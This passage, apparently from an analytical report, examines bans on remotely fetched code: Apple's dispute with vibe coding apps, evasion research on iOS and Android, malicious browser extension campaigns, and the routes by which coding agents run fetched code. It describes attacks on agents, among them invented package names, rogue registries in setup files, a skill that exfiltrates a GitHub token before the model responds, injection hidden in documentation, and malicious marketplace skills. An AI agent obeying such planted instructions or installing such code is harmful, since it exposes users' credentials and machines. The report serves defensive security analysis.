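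Vibecode's condition is harder to explain as a safety measure, because an app made for the iPhone would still have to pass Apple's review before appearing in the App Store. Perhaps previewing an iPhone app requires more access to the phone than previewing a web page, but Apple did not give this reason in its statement to MacRumors. The condition fits the competition argument better, because Vibecode competes with Xcode, Apple's own tool for making apps. Apple had recently added AI agents to Xcode that can build entire apps. The competition lawyer Gene Burrus told The Information that Apple has a history of blocking apps and features that create competition on its platform. heise suggested another motive, that people who make their own web apps may stop buying apps that earn Apple a commission.

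Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the vibe coding app Anything, submitted an update that showed previews in a web browser, a solution Apple was reportedly willing to accept from Replit. Apple blocked the update and removed the app from the store on 26 March, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). 9to5Mac interpreted Apple's position as allowing apps that help people build other apps, but not apps that change their own behaviour by running generated code outside review. If this interpretation is correct, Apple should have accepted the browser preview.

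The company later said that Apple had rejected four technical fixes. In a statement reproduced in 9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps*, it accepted that the rule was meant to stop malicious apps from changing after review but denied that it applied to Anything. The app returned to the store on 3 April and had disappeared again by 6 April, as AppleInsider found. In the meantime, the company had launched a service that let people request an app by text message and built it in the cloud. People could therefore still use their iPhones to generate software even if Apple kept Anything's app out of the store.

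At an event on 30 April, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, denied that Replit's app downloaded new code after approval, called Apple's justification a lie and said he was prepared to prove this in court. He also said Replit had received no clear feedback on the updates it submitted, according to iClarified's *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'* (2026). Apple, however, told MacRumors that it had been in consistent contact with the developer, and heise mentions three phone calls over two months in which Apple suggested solutions.

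On 15 May Masad announced that Replit had "worked things out with Apple" and published an update. AppleInsider (2026) noted that neither company had explained what changed. This makes it hard for other developers to learn from the outcome, because they don't know whether Replit moved its previews, Apple accepted Replit's argument about the virtual machine, or they reached some other compromise.

In early December, Anything told users that it would stop offering its AI app builder. The company had not given a reason, according to *Vibe-Coding Startup Anything Shuts Down Its AI App Builder* (Faisal, 2026). The editor is due to close on 11 December, and apps that Anything hosts will go offline on 4 January 2027 (GeekRadar, *Anything is closing its app builder. Hosted apps go offline January 4*, 2026). The company recommends moving projects to Replit.

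This evidence is not enough to blame Apple for the closure. PYMNTS's *The Vibe-Coding Boom Has Its First Casualties* (2026) reported that two other vibe coding companies, Mocha and Rocket, are also shutting down. Replit, meanwhile, has grown rapidly despite going four months without an iPhone update. Anything is also closing its AI agent platform, a business it expanded into in August.

### Uneven enforcement

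Apple treated similar apps differently. Vercel's v0, which also generates apps, kept publishing updates during the dispute, and Lovable won approval while Replit was still waiting. In *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* (2026), Tsai asked why Apple was blocking updates if the apps had been breaking a longstanding rule from the beginning. Blocking an update leaves the old version in place, so if that version was unsafe, existing users gained no protection. They also missed any bug fixes in the update.

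Smaller developers report similar confusion. *Guideline 2.5.2 Rejection for Educational Coding App*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes two rejections of Kodogram, an app for learning to program. The developer said Kodogram qualified for the guideline's exception for educational apps because users could view and edit all the code before running it. Apple replied on the forum, recommending that the developer book a consultation with its review team. The post gives only the developer's account of the rejections. Kodogram also lets users share projects, so reviewers may have doubted that the code served only an educational purpose.

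One reply is that uneven enforcement is a reason to apply the rule more consistently, not necessarily to change it. Apps that look alike may also work differently in ways outsiders can't see. But some of the unevenness probably comes from the rule itself. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a preview "changes functionality", but they would rarely disagree about whether an app had downloaded a .so file, which is the kind of test Google Play uses. The guideline is deliberately vague, which also makes it harder for honest developers to predict. Replit's app fell from first to third place among free developer tools while its updates were blocked, and the company partly blamed the delay.

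### Which arguments need a central store?

Most code that agents run doesn't come through anything like the App Store, but the review argument can still apply if someone else reviews the code. If a company's security team approves a list of package versions for its agents, an agent that installs something else makes that approval less informative, just as a remote script does for an extension. If nobody has checked the packages, the argument is much weaker. A ban could prevent later changes to them, but the original versions might already be harmful.

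The argument from responsibility is weaker without a store. An anonymous stranger may have written the setup script in the charting task, and no platform can close that person's developer account. Responsibility would then fall mainly on the agent's vendor or on whoever set the agent to work. Recalling harmful code depends even more on central control, since someone must know which machines have it and be able to disable it there. A package registry can withdraw a bad version, but this doesn't delete the copies people have already installed.

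The argument that users can't judge code also applies where there is no store, and it may be stronger for agents. Someone who installs a browser extension chooses it by name, while the shop owner may never learn that the agent installed a charting package. But an agent can read a package's code before running it, which few extension users could do. How much this protects users depends on how well the agent can recognise malicious code.

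The objections would still apply in some form even without a store or a review queue. An approved package can contain harmful code, and an agent restricted to approved versions would have to wait for someone to approve a security fix released that morning.

The competition argument depends on who controls the list of permitted sources. A vendor that earns nothing from packages has little financial reason to exclude any. If it ran a paid marketplace for skills and tool servers and blocked those from elsewhere, it would have much the same incentive as Apple.

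Uneven enforcement might be less of a problem if software applied the rule, because it would always treat the same command the same way. But software could not negotiate a compromise with a developer, as Apple eventually did with Replit.

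## How have the store bans been evaded, and how much have they achieved?

The case for the stores' rules assumes that a self-contained program will keep doing roughly what reviewers saw it do. Developers have evaded the rules in several ways. Some of these methods didn't involve fetching code, so even a perfectly enforced ban on fetched code would have missed them.

### Approved code in a new order

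An iPhone runs an app only if Apple has signed its code, so a developer can't simply send new compiled code to an installed app. In 2011 the security researcher Charlie Miller found a bug that let approved apps create and run new code anyway, and Apple quickly fixed it. *Jekyll on iOS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2013) described a method that needed no such bug and no new code. The team, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, hid the pieces of an attack among an app's normal features and deliberately gave the app a security flaw. After Apple approved the app, their server could use the flaw to run the pieces in a different order.

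The paper illustrates the idea with a greeting card app. The app has good reasons to read the user's contacts, since it sends cards to friends, and to report errors to its developer's server. During Apple's review, the app reads the contacts, sends the cards and reports an error message only if sending fails, so the contacts never reach the server. Once the app is on someone's phone, the server exploits the flaw to make the app jump straight from reading the contacts to sending the report, with the contacts in place of the error message, using only instructions that Apple has signed.

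The team tested the method by modifying an open-source news reader and submitting it to the App Store. Apple approved it after seven days. The researchers downloaded it to their own devices and immediately removed it from the store, and Apple's download figures showed that nobody else had installed it. The app could secretly record video, post tweets, dial phone numbers and read the phone's identity number. On iOS 5, the older of the two systems they tested, it could also send emails and text messages and restart the phone.

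Wang and colleagues doubted that better review would have caught the app. No method can find every flaw in every program, and a developer who plants one can hide it behind unusual conditions and encrypted messages. Apple also reviewed compiled apps without seeing their source code. One weakness of the experiment is that the app contained code it never ran in normal use, which a reviewer might have noticed. The researchers replied that a more careful developer could build the whole attack from working features.

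A change to the operating system stopped part of the attack. In iOS 6, Apple moved the windows for writing emails and text messages into a separate process, so apps could no longer trigger the "Send" button themselves. This kind of protection works even if reviewers don't know that an app is malicious. But it would not protect users of the greeting card app, who have already given the app permission to read their contacts.

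The experiment is old, and iOS has changed a great deal since. It shows what was possible then, though not how often anyone did it. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that reviewing all of an app's code is enough to know what the app will do.

### A switch on the developer's server

Epic Games used a much simpler method in August 2020. On 3 August it sent Apple an update to the game Fortnite that contained a hidden second way to pay for in-game items, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Epic switched it on ten days later, which let players pay Epic directly at a lower price than through Apple's payment system, from which Apple took a commission. Apple removed the game from the App Store within hours.

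The payment feature was already in the package that Apple had approved, so Epic didn't need to send any new code. Epic called the change a "hotfix", meaning an update that takes effect without a new version of the app. It had already used hotfixes to turn on hundreds of new features and events in Fortnite, apparently without objection from Apple. This one was different because Epic knew that its contract forbade the feature, and it hid the feature from reviewers. Epic's security staff had attacked the code to make sure that Apple couldn't discover its purpose.

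In the lawsuit that followed, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled for Apple on breach of contract but found that Apple had violated California's law against unfair competition, as GamesBeat's *Epic Games is launching the Free Fortnite Cup* reported. She accepted that developers commonly use hotfixes to activate content, but faulted Epic for secretly enabling a substantive feature in deliberate violation of its agreement. On this view, what the developer disclosed matters much more than the technical method.

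The case is weak evidence of how quickly a store would catch someone who wanted to stay hidden, because Epic expected Apple to remove the game and had prepared a publicity campaign for that day. It also shows that breaking a store's rules doesn't always harm users, who in this case paid less.

### Interpreters and live patches

An interpreter inside the app gives a developer more freedom than a switch. JSPatch, an open-source library for iPhone apps, let developers replace parts of a running app with JavaScript from their own server. Rollout sold a similar service. Both appealed to developers who wanted to fix a bug the same day rather than wait for Apple's review.

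In March 2017 Apple warned developers who used these tools and told them to remove the code from their apps. It objected to the capability itself, whatever the developer had used it for. Someone who intercepted the download could replace even an honest developer's patch with malicious code.

Apple could detect JSPatch fairly easily, because a well-known library leaves recognisable traces in every app that includes it. Software can search for those traces without analysing what the app does. Developers who wanted to keep patching could write their own interpreter, but that takes more work, and most honest developers would have little reason to risk their account. The warning therefore probably worked much better against ordinary developers using JSPatch than it would have against an attacker.

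### Downloading the code anyway

Some developers have ignored the rules. The best measurements come from Android in 2012 and 2013, when Google was just beginning to restrict apps' use of downloaded code. In April 2013 it changed its Google Play policy to bar apps from updating their own compiled code by any method other than Google Play's. The same month, Poeplau, Fratantonio and colleagues tested whether Google would notice an app that downloaded code (*Execute This! Analyzing Unsafe and Malicious Dynamic Code Loading in Android Applications*, 2014).

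Their test app did almost nothing except show a download button. Pressing the button fetched a file from the researchers' server and ran whatever code was in it. Google Play accepted the app in about 90 minutes. The server's records showed that Google's automatic scanner, Bouncer, hadn't requested the file. By July, 255 people had installed the app although nobody had advertised it, and Google had not removed it. The experiment put none of them at risk, because the server sent code only to the researchers' own devices, and the code only opened a browser.

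The test app may not have broken the new rule, because it loaded a separate file and the rule covered only apps that replaced their own code. This weakens the test as evidence against a ban. Google's current policy is broader and would clearly forbid the app.

The researchers also gave a known piece of Android malware to 46 antivirus scanners, and 33 recognised it. They then wrote an app that would download the same malware and ask the user to install it. None of the scanners flagged that app.

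One obvious response is to reject every app that can load outside code. When Poeplau and colleagues analysed 1,632 popular apps, each with over a million installations, they found that this would have affected a large share of them:

| Technique | Share of apps |
|---|---|
| Running another program on the device | 23.2% |
| Asking the user to install another app | 9.5% |
| Loading extra Java code | 5.0% |
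| Loading code compiled for the processor | 4.3% |
| Loading code from another installed app | 0.8% |
| At least one of these | 32.5% |

The total overstates how many apps fetched code. Most apps in the first row ran programs that came with Android, and apps usually loaded processor code from their own package. But many developers had ordinary reasons to fetch code from elsewhere. Facebook used direct installation in April 2013 to test updates on selected users. Advertising companies updated the code that displayed their adverts without waiting for each app's developer to release a new version, and some games loaded extra levels that contained code.

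Honest developers often did this unsafely. The analysis flagged 151 of the apps (9.25%) as vulnerable because an attacker could replace the code they loaded with malicious code. Some fetched code over unencrypted connections, and others saved it where any other app could alter it. An attacker could have reached more than 30,000 apps, with tens of millions of users, by exploiting two popular frameworks (shared code that developers build apps on).

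Criminals have used the method too. Poeplau and colleagues cite an earlier survey of Android malware that found samples downloading their harmful code after installation. More recently, the banking malware Anatsa has reached phones through document readers that passed Google Play's review and fetched the malicious code later.

### Extensions that changed after years of good behaviour

Browser extensions are a more recent test of such bans. Google has strictly banned remotely hosted code in extensions for years, but attackers have kept fetching it, often through extensions that users had good reason to trust.

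The security company Koi traced a group it named ShadyPanda over seven years. In 2023 the group published 145 extensions, mostly wallpaper and productivity tools, that quietly earned commission on users' purchases. In early 2024 it moved on to redirecting people's searches, but the stores removed those extensions within weeks or months. Five other extensions did what they advertised for years. The group had uploaded three of them in 2018 and 2019, including Clean Master, which gained more than 200,000 users and a "Featured" label from Google. In mid-2024, after the five had passed 300,000 installations, an update turned them into a backdoor.

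Every hour, the updated extensions downloaded JavaScript from the group's server and ran it with full access to the browser's extension functions. Browsers normally block extensions from running downloaded text as code, but the group got around this with its own 158-kilobyte JavaScript interpreter. The extensions also switched to harmless behavior whenever someone opened the browser's developer tools. When Koi published its report in late 2025, the backdoor had been working for over a year.

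Koi concludes that stores check extensions at submission but don't monitor them afterwards. That is only part of the problem, because the stores distributed the update that contained the backdoor. A reviewer who examined that update closely could have found the interpreter and the code that fetched instructions for it. Koi sells software that monitors extensions after installation, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that review isn't enough.

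A campaign called Superior followed a similar pattern in 2026. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) presents the security company Socket's findings on it. According to CyberInsider, the attackers created 14 of the extensions and acquired the other five from legitimate developers. One of the five, a tool for copying text from websites that block copying, had about 70,000 users on Chrome and 10,000 on Edge when the attackers added malicious code.

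The Superior extensions kept a connection open to the attackers' servers, which sent encrypted JavaScript modules for the extensions to store and run later. Socket found 16 modules in one extension, including some that emptied cryptocurrency wallets and others that copied what people typed into password fields. To run the modules inside web pages, the extensions removed a security setting that websites use to block unauthorised scripts. They did this with the rule-based system that Google had promoted to ad blockers as a safer alternative to code. Google removed the Chrome version of the copying tool, but the Edge version was still serving malware when Socket published its report.

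Attackers can also hide the code that fetches other code. In the GhostPoster campaign, some extensions stored JavaScript inside their logo's image file, according to TechRadar's *More malicious browser extensions uncovered*. The extensions then used that code to download the main program from a server. ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported that some of the extensions had been active since 2020.

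On 24 December 2024, an employee of Cyberhaven, which makes software to prevent data leaks, fell for a phishing email that gave an attacker access to the company's Chrome Web Store account. The attacker used it to publish a malicious version of Cyberhaven's extension, which had over 400,000 users according to GBHackers' *Cyberhaven Hacked*. The malicious code became active at 1:32 the next morning (UTC), as TechRadar's *Google Chrome extensions targeted by hackers to steal user passwords* reported. Cyberhaven noticed at 11:54 that evening and removed the package within an hour.

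| Case | Reported reach | How the harmful behaviour arrived | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadyPanda's backdoor | Over 300,000 installations | Store update, then JavaScript fetched every hour | Over a year |
| Superior | About 80,000 users of one acquired extension | Harmful versions in the stores, then encrypted modules from a server | Up to six months for the malicious versions |
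| GhostPoster | Over 840,000 installations | Code hidden in an image, then a program from a server | Some extensions active since 2020 |
| Cyberhaven | Over 400,000 users | Store update from a hijacked account, with downloaded settings | About 22 hours |

Cyberhaven probably responded quickly mainly because the extension still had an honest owner with a security team. Clean Master had no such oversight because its owner was the attacker. Even so, the malicious code in Cyberhaven's extension was active for about 25 hours over Christmas, and browsers had installed the update automatically. DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025) linked the attack to a months-long effort against several companies.

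Cyberhaven's case also shows how much an attacker can do with data alone. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton examined the malicious version and found code designed to communicate with the attacker's servers, from which the extension downloaded a settings file. Days later, Cyberhaven found that a small number of computers had received a different settings file, which contained web addresses for ChatGPT. It seems the attacker could point the same code at a different service just by changing the settings. A ban on fetched code would not have prevented this, because the harmful code was in the package all along.

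### Harm that needed no fetched code

Many of the largest recent campaigns relied on code already in the package. ShadyPanda's five backdoored extensions had about 300,000 installations, but another five from the same publisher had over 4 million on Edge. Koi found that the most popular of them, a new tab page called WeTab, recorded every address people visited, every search and every mouse click, and sent the data to 17 domains. Microsoft told Tom's Guide that it had since removed from its store all the extensions identified as malicious.

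In June 2026 Microsoft described an extension that used a web address resembling that of Perplexity, an AI search service. The extension's settings made it the browser's default search provider, so searches typed into the address bar went through an unrelated server first. Any Chrome extension can use this setting by declaring it in its package. *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a much larger group, with 13.4 million installations, that also sent searches through its operators' servers.

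Other extensions received their instructions as data. In another investigation, Koi found a video downloader that fetched new settings every three hours and used them to change Chrome's network rules. In February 2026, SecurityWeek's *Over 300 Malicious Chrome Extensions Caught Leaking or Stealing User Data* reported that 287 extensions were sending out people's browsing history or search results. Extensions can do both of these things with the code they ship with.

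Installation counts are a poor measure of how serious a problem fetched code is. An extension that records browsing history does limited, predictable harm, whereas a backdoor that fetches new code every hour can steal passwords one day and something else the next. The counts also include people who removed an extension long ago or never used it.

### What the figures can show

A good test of the bans would compare similar apps or extensions before and after a ban, and count how many turned malicious by fetching code. None of the reports on these campaigns makes that comparison. It would be difficult even with the stores' full records, because Manifest V3 changed extensions' permissions at the same time as it banned remote code, and cryptocurrency has given attackers new things to steal.

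Google reported that potentially malicious downloads from its Android store fell by 40% between the first and second halves of 2011, while it was introducing its Bouncer scanner. The rule on self-updates came only in 2013, so if Google's checks caused the drop, it was through scanning. Around the same time, up to 5–8% of the apps in some alternative Android stores with weaker checks were malicious. This also suggests that review helps, although those stores attracted pirated copies of popular apps, in which malware is easy to hide.

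Rejection totals are harder to interpret. Google said it blocked 2.36 million rule-breaking apps from Google Play in 2024, and Apple terminates at least 100,000 accounts a year. A high total could mean that reviewers catch more bad apps or that developers submit more of them. The totals also count misleading descriptions and other minor offences alongside dangerous software. Above all, they leave out the apps that reviewers wrongly approved. A store that missed half the malicious apps it received could publish the same total as one that missed almost none, if it received more of them.

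Reports from security companies have the opposite problem, since they describe only what reviewers missed and someone else later found. Nobody knows how many extensions resemble Clean Master in its first five years. The reports also can't show how many attackers gave up because of the rules. The known size of a campaign can also grow as researchers link it to others. Koi later attributed ShadyPanda, GhostPoster and a third campaign to one actor and put the total at 8.8 million users, according to HotHardware's *DarkSpectre Malware Campaign Infected 8.8 Million Chrome, Edge & Firefox Users*.

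The university experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers knew in advance which apps could misbehave. However, each team submitted only one app, which is enough to show that review can fail but not how often. A store could estimate and publish its own failure rate by regularly submitting disguised test apps without telling its reviewers.

### What a ban on fetched code can reach

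A ban probably does the most good among developers who intend to follow it. The 151 vulnerable Android apps came from apparently honest developers, but attackers could have exploited them by replacing the code they downloaded. If the apps had shipped with all their code, attackers would have had no download to replace, whether or not reviewers could catch developers who evade the ban.

The ban also makes it easier to recognise dishonest developers. When a third of popular Android apps used some technique for loading code, Google couldn't treat the technique as a sign of malware. Under a ban, a reviewer who finds code for fetching and running a remote program can reject the app without knowing what the program does. Reviewers could have rejected Clean Master's update on that basis if they had noticed the interpreter.

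Poeplau and colleagues nevertheless opposed a complete ban, because it would take a useful tool away from developers. They proposed that Android should refuse to run any outside code without a valid signature from someone who had checked it. That would have stopped the test app and the hijacked downloads, while letting the makers of a shared framework update it separately. It would not have stopped the greeting card app or Fortnite's payment switch, where the code was already approved.

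A ban mainly makes more work for determined attackers. ShadyPanda had to supply an interpreter, GhostPoster hid code in pictures, and the people behind Superior bought extensions that already had users. Some of this would have been worthwhile even without a ban, since a trusted extension is valuable to any attacker. But the interpreter looks like a direct response to the browser's block on running downloaded text. Supplying it took little effort relative to the access gained to 300,000 browsers, and ShadyPanda would have had to work harder if reviewers had spotted it sooner.

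The ban has the least effect when the harmful code arrives in an update that the store delivers. In August 2026, CyberInsider described a network of Firefox extensions, some of which had been harmless until updates made them steal cryptocurrency. Cyber Security News reported the same pattern in a 2025 campaign that reached over 1.7 million users through automatic updates, including more than 100,000 who had installed a colour picker with a verified badge. Stores could review updates more closely, especially after an extension changes hands, or further restrict what an installed extension can access.

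Even then, a ban that the software enforces would restrict what the attacker can do next. The operators of Clean Master could change its purpose every hour without telling anyone. If the browser had stopped them from running fetched code, they would have needed to submit a new version for anything the existing code couldn't do.

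## How do agents come to run fetched code, and what harm has followed?

ShadyPanda's operators had to hide an interpreter in a browser extension before the extension could run their downloaded scripts. A coding agent already has an interpreter and a package manager, and its user expects it to use both. To reach the user's machine, an attacker only has to get harmful code into something the agent fetches during ordinary work.

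### Five routes onto the machine

Agents probably run fetched code most often through a package manager. Suppose the shop owner's agent decides it needs a charting package and runs `pip install` with the package's name. The command fetches the newest compatible version from PyPI, the main registry for Python, along with every package it depends on. Some packages run code during installation, and others only when a script imports them.

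When the agent installs the charting package it chose, it also installs dependencies chosen by the package's developers. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an earlier finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). The remaining checks are the owner, who could refuse if the agent asks for approval, and the agent, which could read the package's code before installing it.

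When an agent clones a repository, the project's author decides most of what happens next. The agent copies the project to disk and runs the setup commands in its README file. These commands might install a list of packages, add a second registry to fetch them from, or start a build script. The user or the agent chose the project, perhaps because of its description. The agent can check the project's own files before running anything, since they are already on disk, but it may pass a long list of packages to the package manager without reading the list.

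A local tool server often starts through a launcher, such as `uvx` for Python or `npx` for JavaScript. The user enters the launch command in a settings file once. Whenever the agent or code editor starts the server, the launcher downloads whatever is missing and runs it. If the settings specify the latest version, each start can bring in new code, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*. A server the user chose months ago may therefore run a version that nobody selected. The model isn't involved in this step, so its ability to recognise malicious code doesn't help.

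A skill can come from a marketplace or arrive inside a cloned repository. Claude Code loads the skills in a project's `.claude/skills/` folder once the user has trusted the project, so people can acquire a skill without knowingly installing anything. Normally the model reads a skill and then decides whether to run its commands. But a skill's author can also mark commands for Claude Code to run first, so that their output (a list of recent changes, say) is in the text the model reads. The user could have read those commands beforehand, but the model has no chance to review them before they run.

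Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) describes a test of this with Clawsights, a real skill that offered to rank people's use of Claude Code. The skill instructed the agent to send the user's GitHub login token to the Clawsights website. Datadog changed the destination to an address it controlled and ran the skill with Claude Opus 4.6, which recognised the theft and refused. Datadog then moved the theft into commands that run before the model responds. Claude Code sent the token, and the model then said it would not execute the skill. In later tests with the newer Opus 4.7, Claude Code ran the skill without identifying the theft, though Datadog cautions against treating this as a fixed property of the model.

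The remaining route is an installer run with `curl | bash`, a command the agent usually copies from a README, a web page or a skill. Whoever controls the web address chooses the code and can change it between runs. An agent could save the installer and read it first, but the one-line command runs it immediately. The command also leaves no version number or registry record to check afterwards.

### Package names that models invent

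Programmers use all these routes too, and they rarely read the code they install. Language models add a risk because they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers one of the invented names, the next person or agent to follow the recommendation installs the attacker's code.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the packages they recommended against lists of real ones. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages and open models 21.7%, with 205,474 different invented names in total. The team then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. The recurring names are more useful to an attacker, who can find them by asking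 a model ordinary programming questions.

Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. They did no better than the best commercial model of 2024, though DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, now did about as well as the others. 104 of the invented names came from all five models, so an attacker who registered one of those names could target users of several companies' models.

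Churilov also estimated how often people register such names, partly thanks to a mistake that had left the list of names that all the models invented public since 30 April. By November, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, and the published names were registered no more often than the rest. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of them. At least 23 other names that models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

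Attackers could therefore exploit invented names, but so far they seem to have done so rarely, and none of the large incidents described below depended on one. Neither study tested agents, which can search a registry and will see an error if a package doesn't exist. The error protects them only until someone registers the name.

### What agents notice and what they miss

Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of coding agent and model on small Python projects whose setup files contained a trap. Each agent got the same request to install the project and check that it worked, with no mention of security. The agent passed only if it avoided or flagged the problem before installing the package in question. Added together, the nine combinations did as follows:

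| Trap in the project | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 |
| Plausible variant of a name, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 |
| Extra registry at an address on the user's own machine | 17 of 90 |
| Extra registry on an outside website | 30 of 90 |
| Extra registry named only inside the list of packages | 25 of 90 |
| Version with a published security flaw | 0 of 270 |
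| Error message recommending an unrelated package | 90 of 90 |

Agents were good at noticing a wrong name but not a wrong source. Most of the models seem to have treated the second registry as routine configuration, since companies that keep private packages normally have one.

The result depended on the coding tool as well as the model. On the same project, Claude Opus 4.8 caught the registry on the user's own machine in all 10 runs with Claude Code but only 9 of 30 with GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the outside registry in every run with Copilot CLI and none with Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the Opus result to a pause for approval in Claude Code and the Sonnet result to security advice in Copilot's built-in instructions.

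When Opus did catch the bad registry, it downloaded the suspect package without installing it, unpacked the files and found code that searched for passwords and keys. Sonnet could identify versions with known security flaws, but it rarely objected to them until the researchers told it to check. That instruction raised its refusals on one such package from 2 runs in 10 to all 10.

These tests had no human comparison group, so they can't show that agents are easier to fool than a programmer in a hurry. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people across 117,062 dependency changes. Agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities 2.46% of the time, and Bagmar and Saraf give the figure for people as 1.64%. The difference is less than one percentage point, and a package with a known flaw is much less dangerous than one written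 to steal passwords.

Prompt injection gives attackers another way to choose what an agent fetches. In the tests, every agent refused to follow an error message's instruction to install a package, but most accepted a dangerous registry listed in the project's own setup files. Bagmar and Saraf cite similar findings by Qu and colleagues, in which openly malicious instructions never succeeded against well-defended coding agents, but the same attack hidden in documentation succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of attempts.

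A person typing an installation command might notice an unfamiliar web address before pressing Enter, but an agent allowed to run commands without asking removes that chance to check. The damage can also be greater on a programmer's machine, where code running outside a sandbox may find credentials for GitHub, cloud services and package registries. Registry credentials are especially valuable to a thief, who can use them to publish malware under the victim's name.

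### LiteLLM, March 2026

On 19 March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that software projects run automatically. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links this to a series of attacks that went on to infect npm packages and a second security scanner. The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, which LiteLLM's maintainers used in their release process. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the compromise exposed an API token, a secret key that can give its holder the right to publish. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

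The malware collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Willison (2026) explained in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the first version ran only if a program imported the infected part of the package. The second ran every time Python started, so installing the package was enough.

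FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) was the first public warning of the attack. FutureSearch makes AI research tools, and one of its engineers had an old tool server in Cursor, an AI code editor. The server depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version. According to FutureSearch, the second malicious version was uploaded at 10:52 UTC. At 10:58 Cursor started the tool server, and the launcher fetched that version. A bug made the malware launch copies of itself until 11,000 processes were running, and by 11:09 the engineer had forced the laptop to restart.

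In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, the engineer blames an unpinned dependency and a convenient launcher. No prompt injection was involved, and no model made a bad decision. Claude Code helped with the investigation. It at first attributed the suspicious commands to itself, then found the malicious package in the launcher's cache and reproduced the attack in an isolated container. Without the bug in the malware, the compromise might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

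Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but its warning covers everyone who installed the package before 16:00. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* says PyPI did not block downloads until 13:38, which would mean the versions were available for three hours. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. If the longer period is correct, the total is higher.

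Downloads can outnumber victims because automated build systems may fetch the same package many times a day. Hnyk's count also combines downloads by agents, people and build systems. Hnyk found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM did not restrict its version in a way that would have kept the malicious ones out. LiteLLM's official container image did restrict the version, and its users were unaffected.

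### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent, and ClawHub is its public marketplace for skills. In early February 2026, security researchers found that attackers were uploading malicious skills in bulk. These skills usually offered something ordinary, such as help with cryptocurrency trading, but told the agent or its user to first install another program, which was the malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found this pattern in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub.

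*Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, by the security company Snyk, describes a skill that posed as the marketplace's own command-line tool. Snyk found the skill on 2 February. It was gone the next day, but a variant with almost 100 installations was still available. In a wider survey for Snyk dated 5 February, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) confirmed 76 malicious skills, eight of which were still available.

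Other counts are much higher. Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, a figure it later raised to 824 as the marketplace grew. *SkillGate* (2026) repeats another source's count of 1,184, or roughly 20% of listed skills. All these totals are counts of listings, and attackers often published the same thing many times. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that one attacker had generated more than 40 skills from a single pattern. The 824 malicious skills could therefore be the work of a few groups, and the total doesn't show how many people ran the malware.

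Surveys of skills in general give far lower shares than Koi's:

| Survey | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, mostly ClawHub | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues, ClawHub | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |

The difference is partly due to method. Snyk's researchers counted only cases they had confirmed by hand and didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) also counts only confirmed cases. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) uses the marketplace's own automated verdicts on the skills available on 31 May. By then, ClawHub had presumably removed many of the skills reported in February.

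The count of malicious skills also depends heavily on the reviewer's threshold. ClawHub's automated review classified 206 skills as malicious and another 25,504, or 38% of the total, as "suspicious". It relied on three scanners that rarely agreed, and all three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, while Koi and Snyk sell security products, so each has some interest in how large the problem looks. The low figures are probably a fair guide to ClawHub in May, but someone browsing it in the first week of February may have faced a much higher risk.

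### How many skills fetch code while running?

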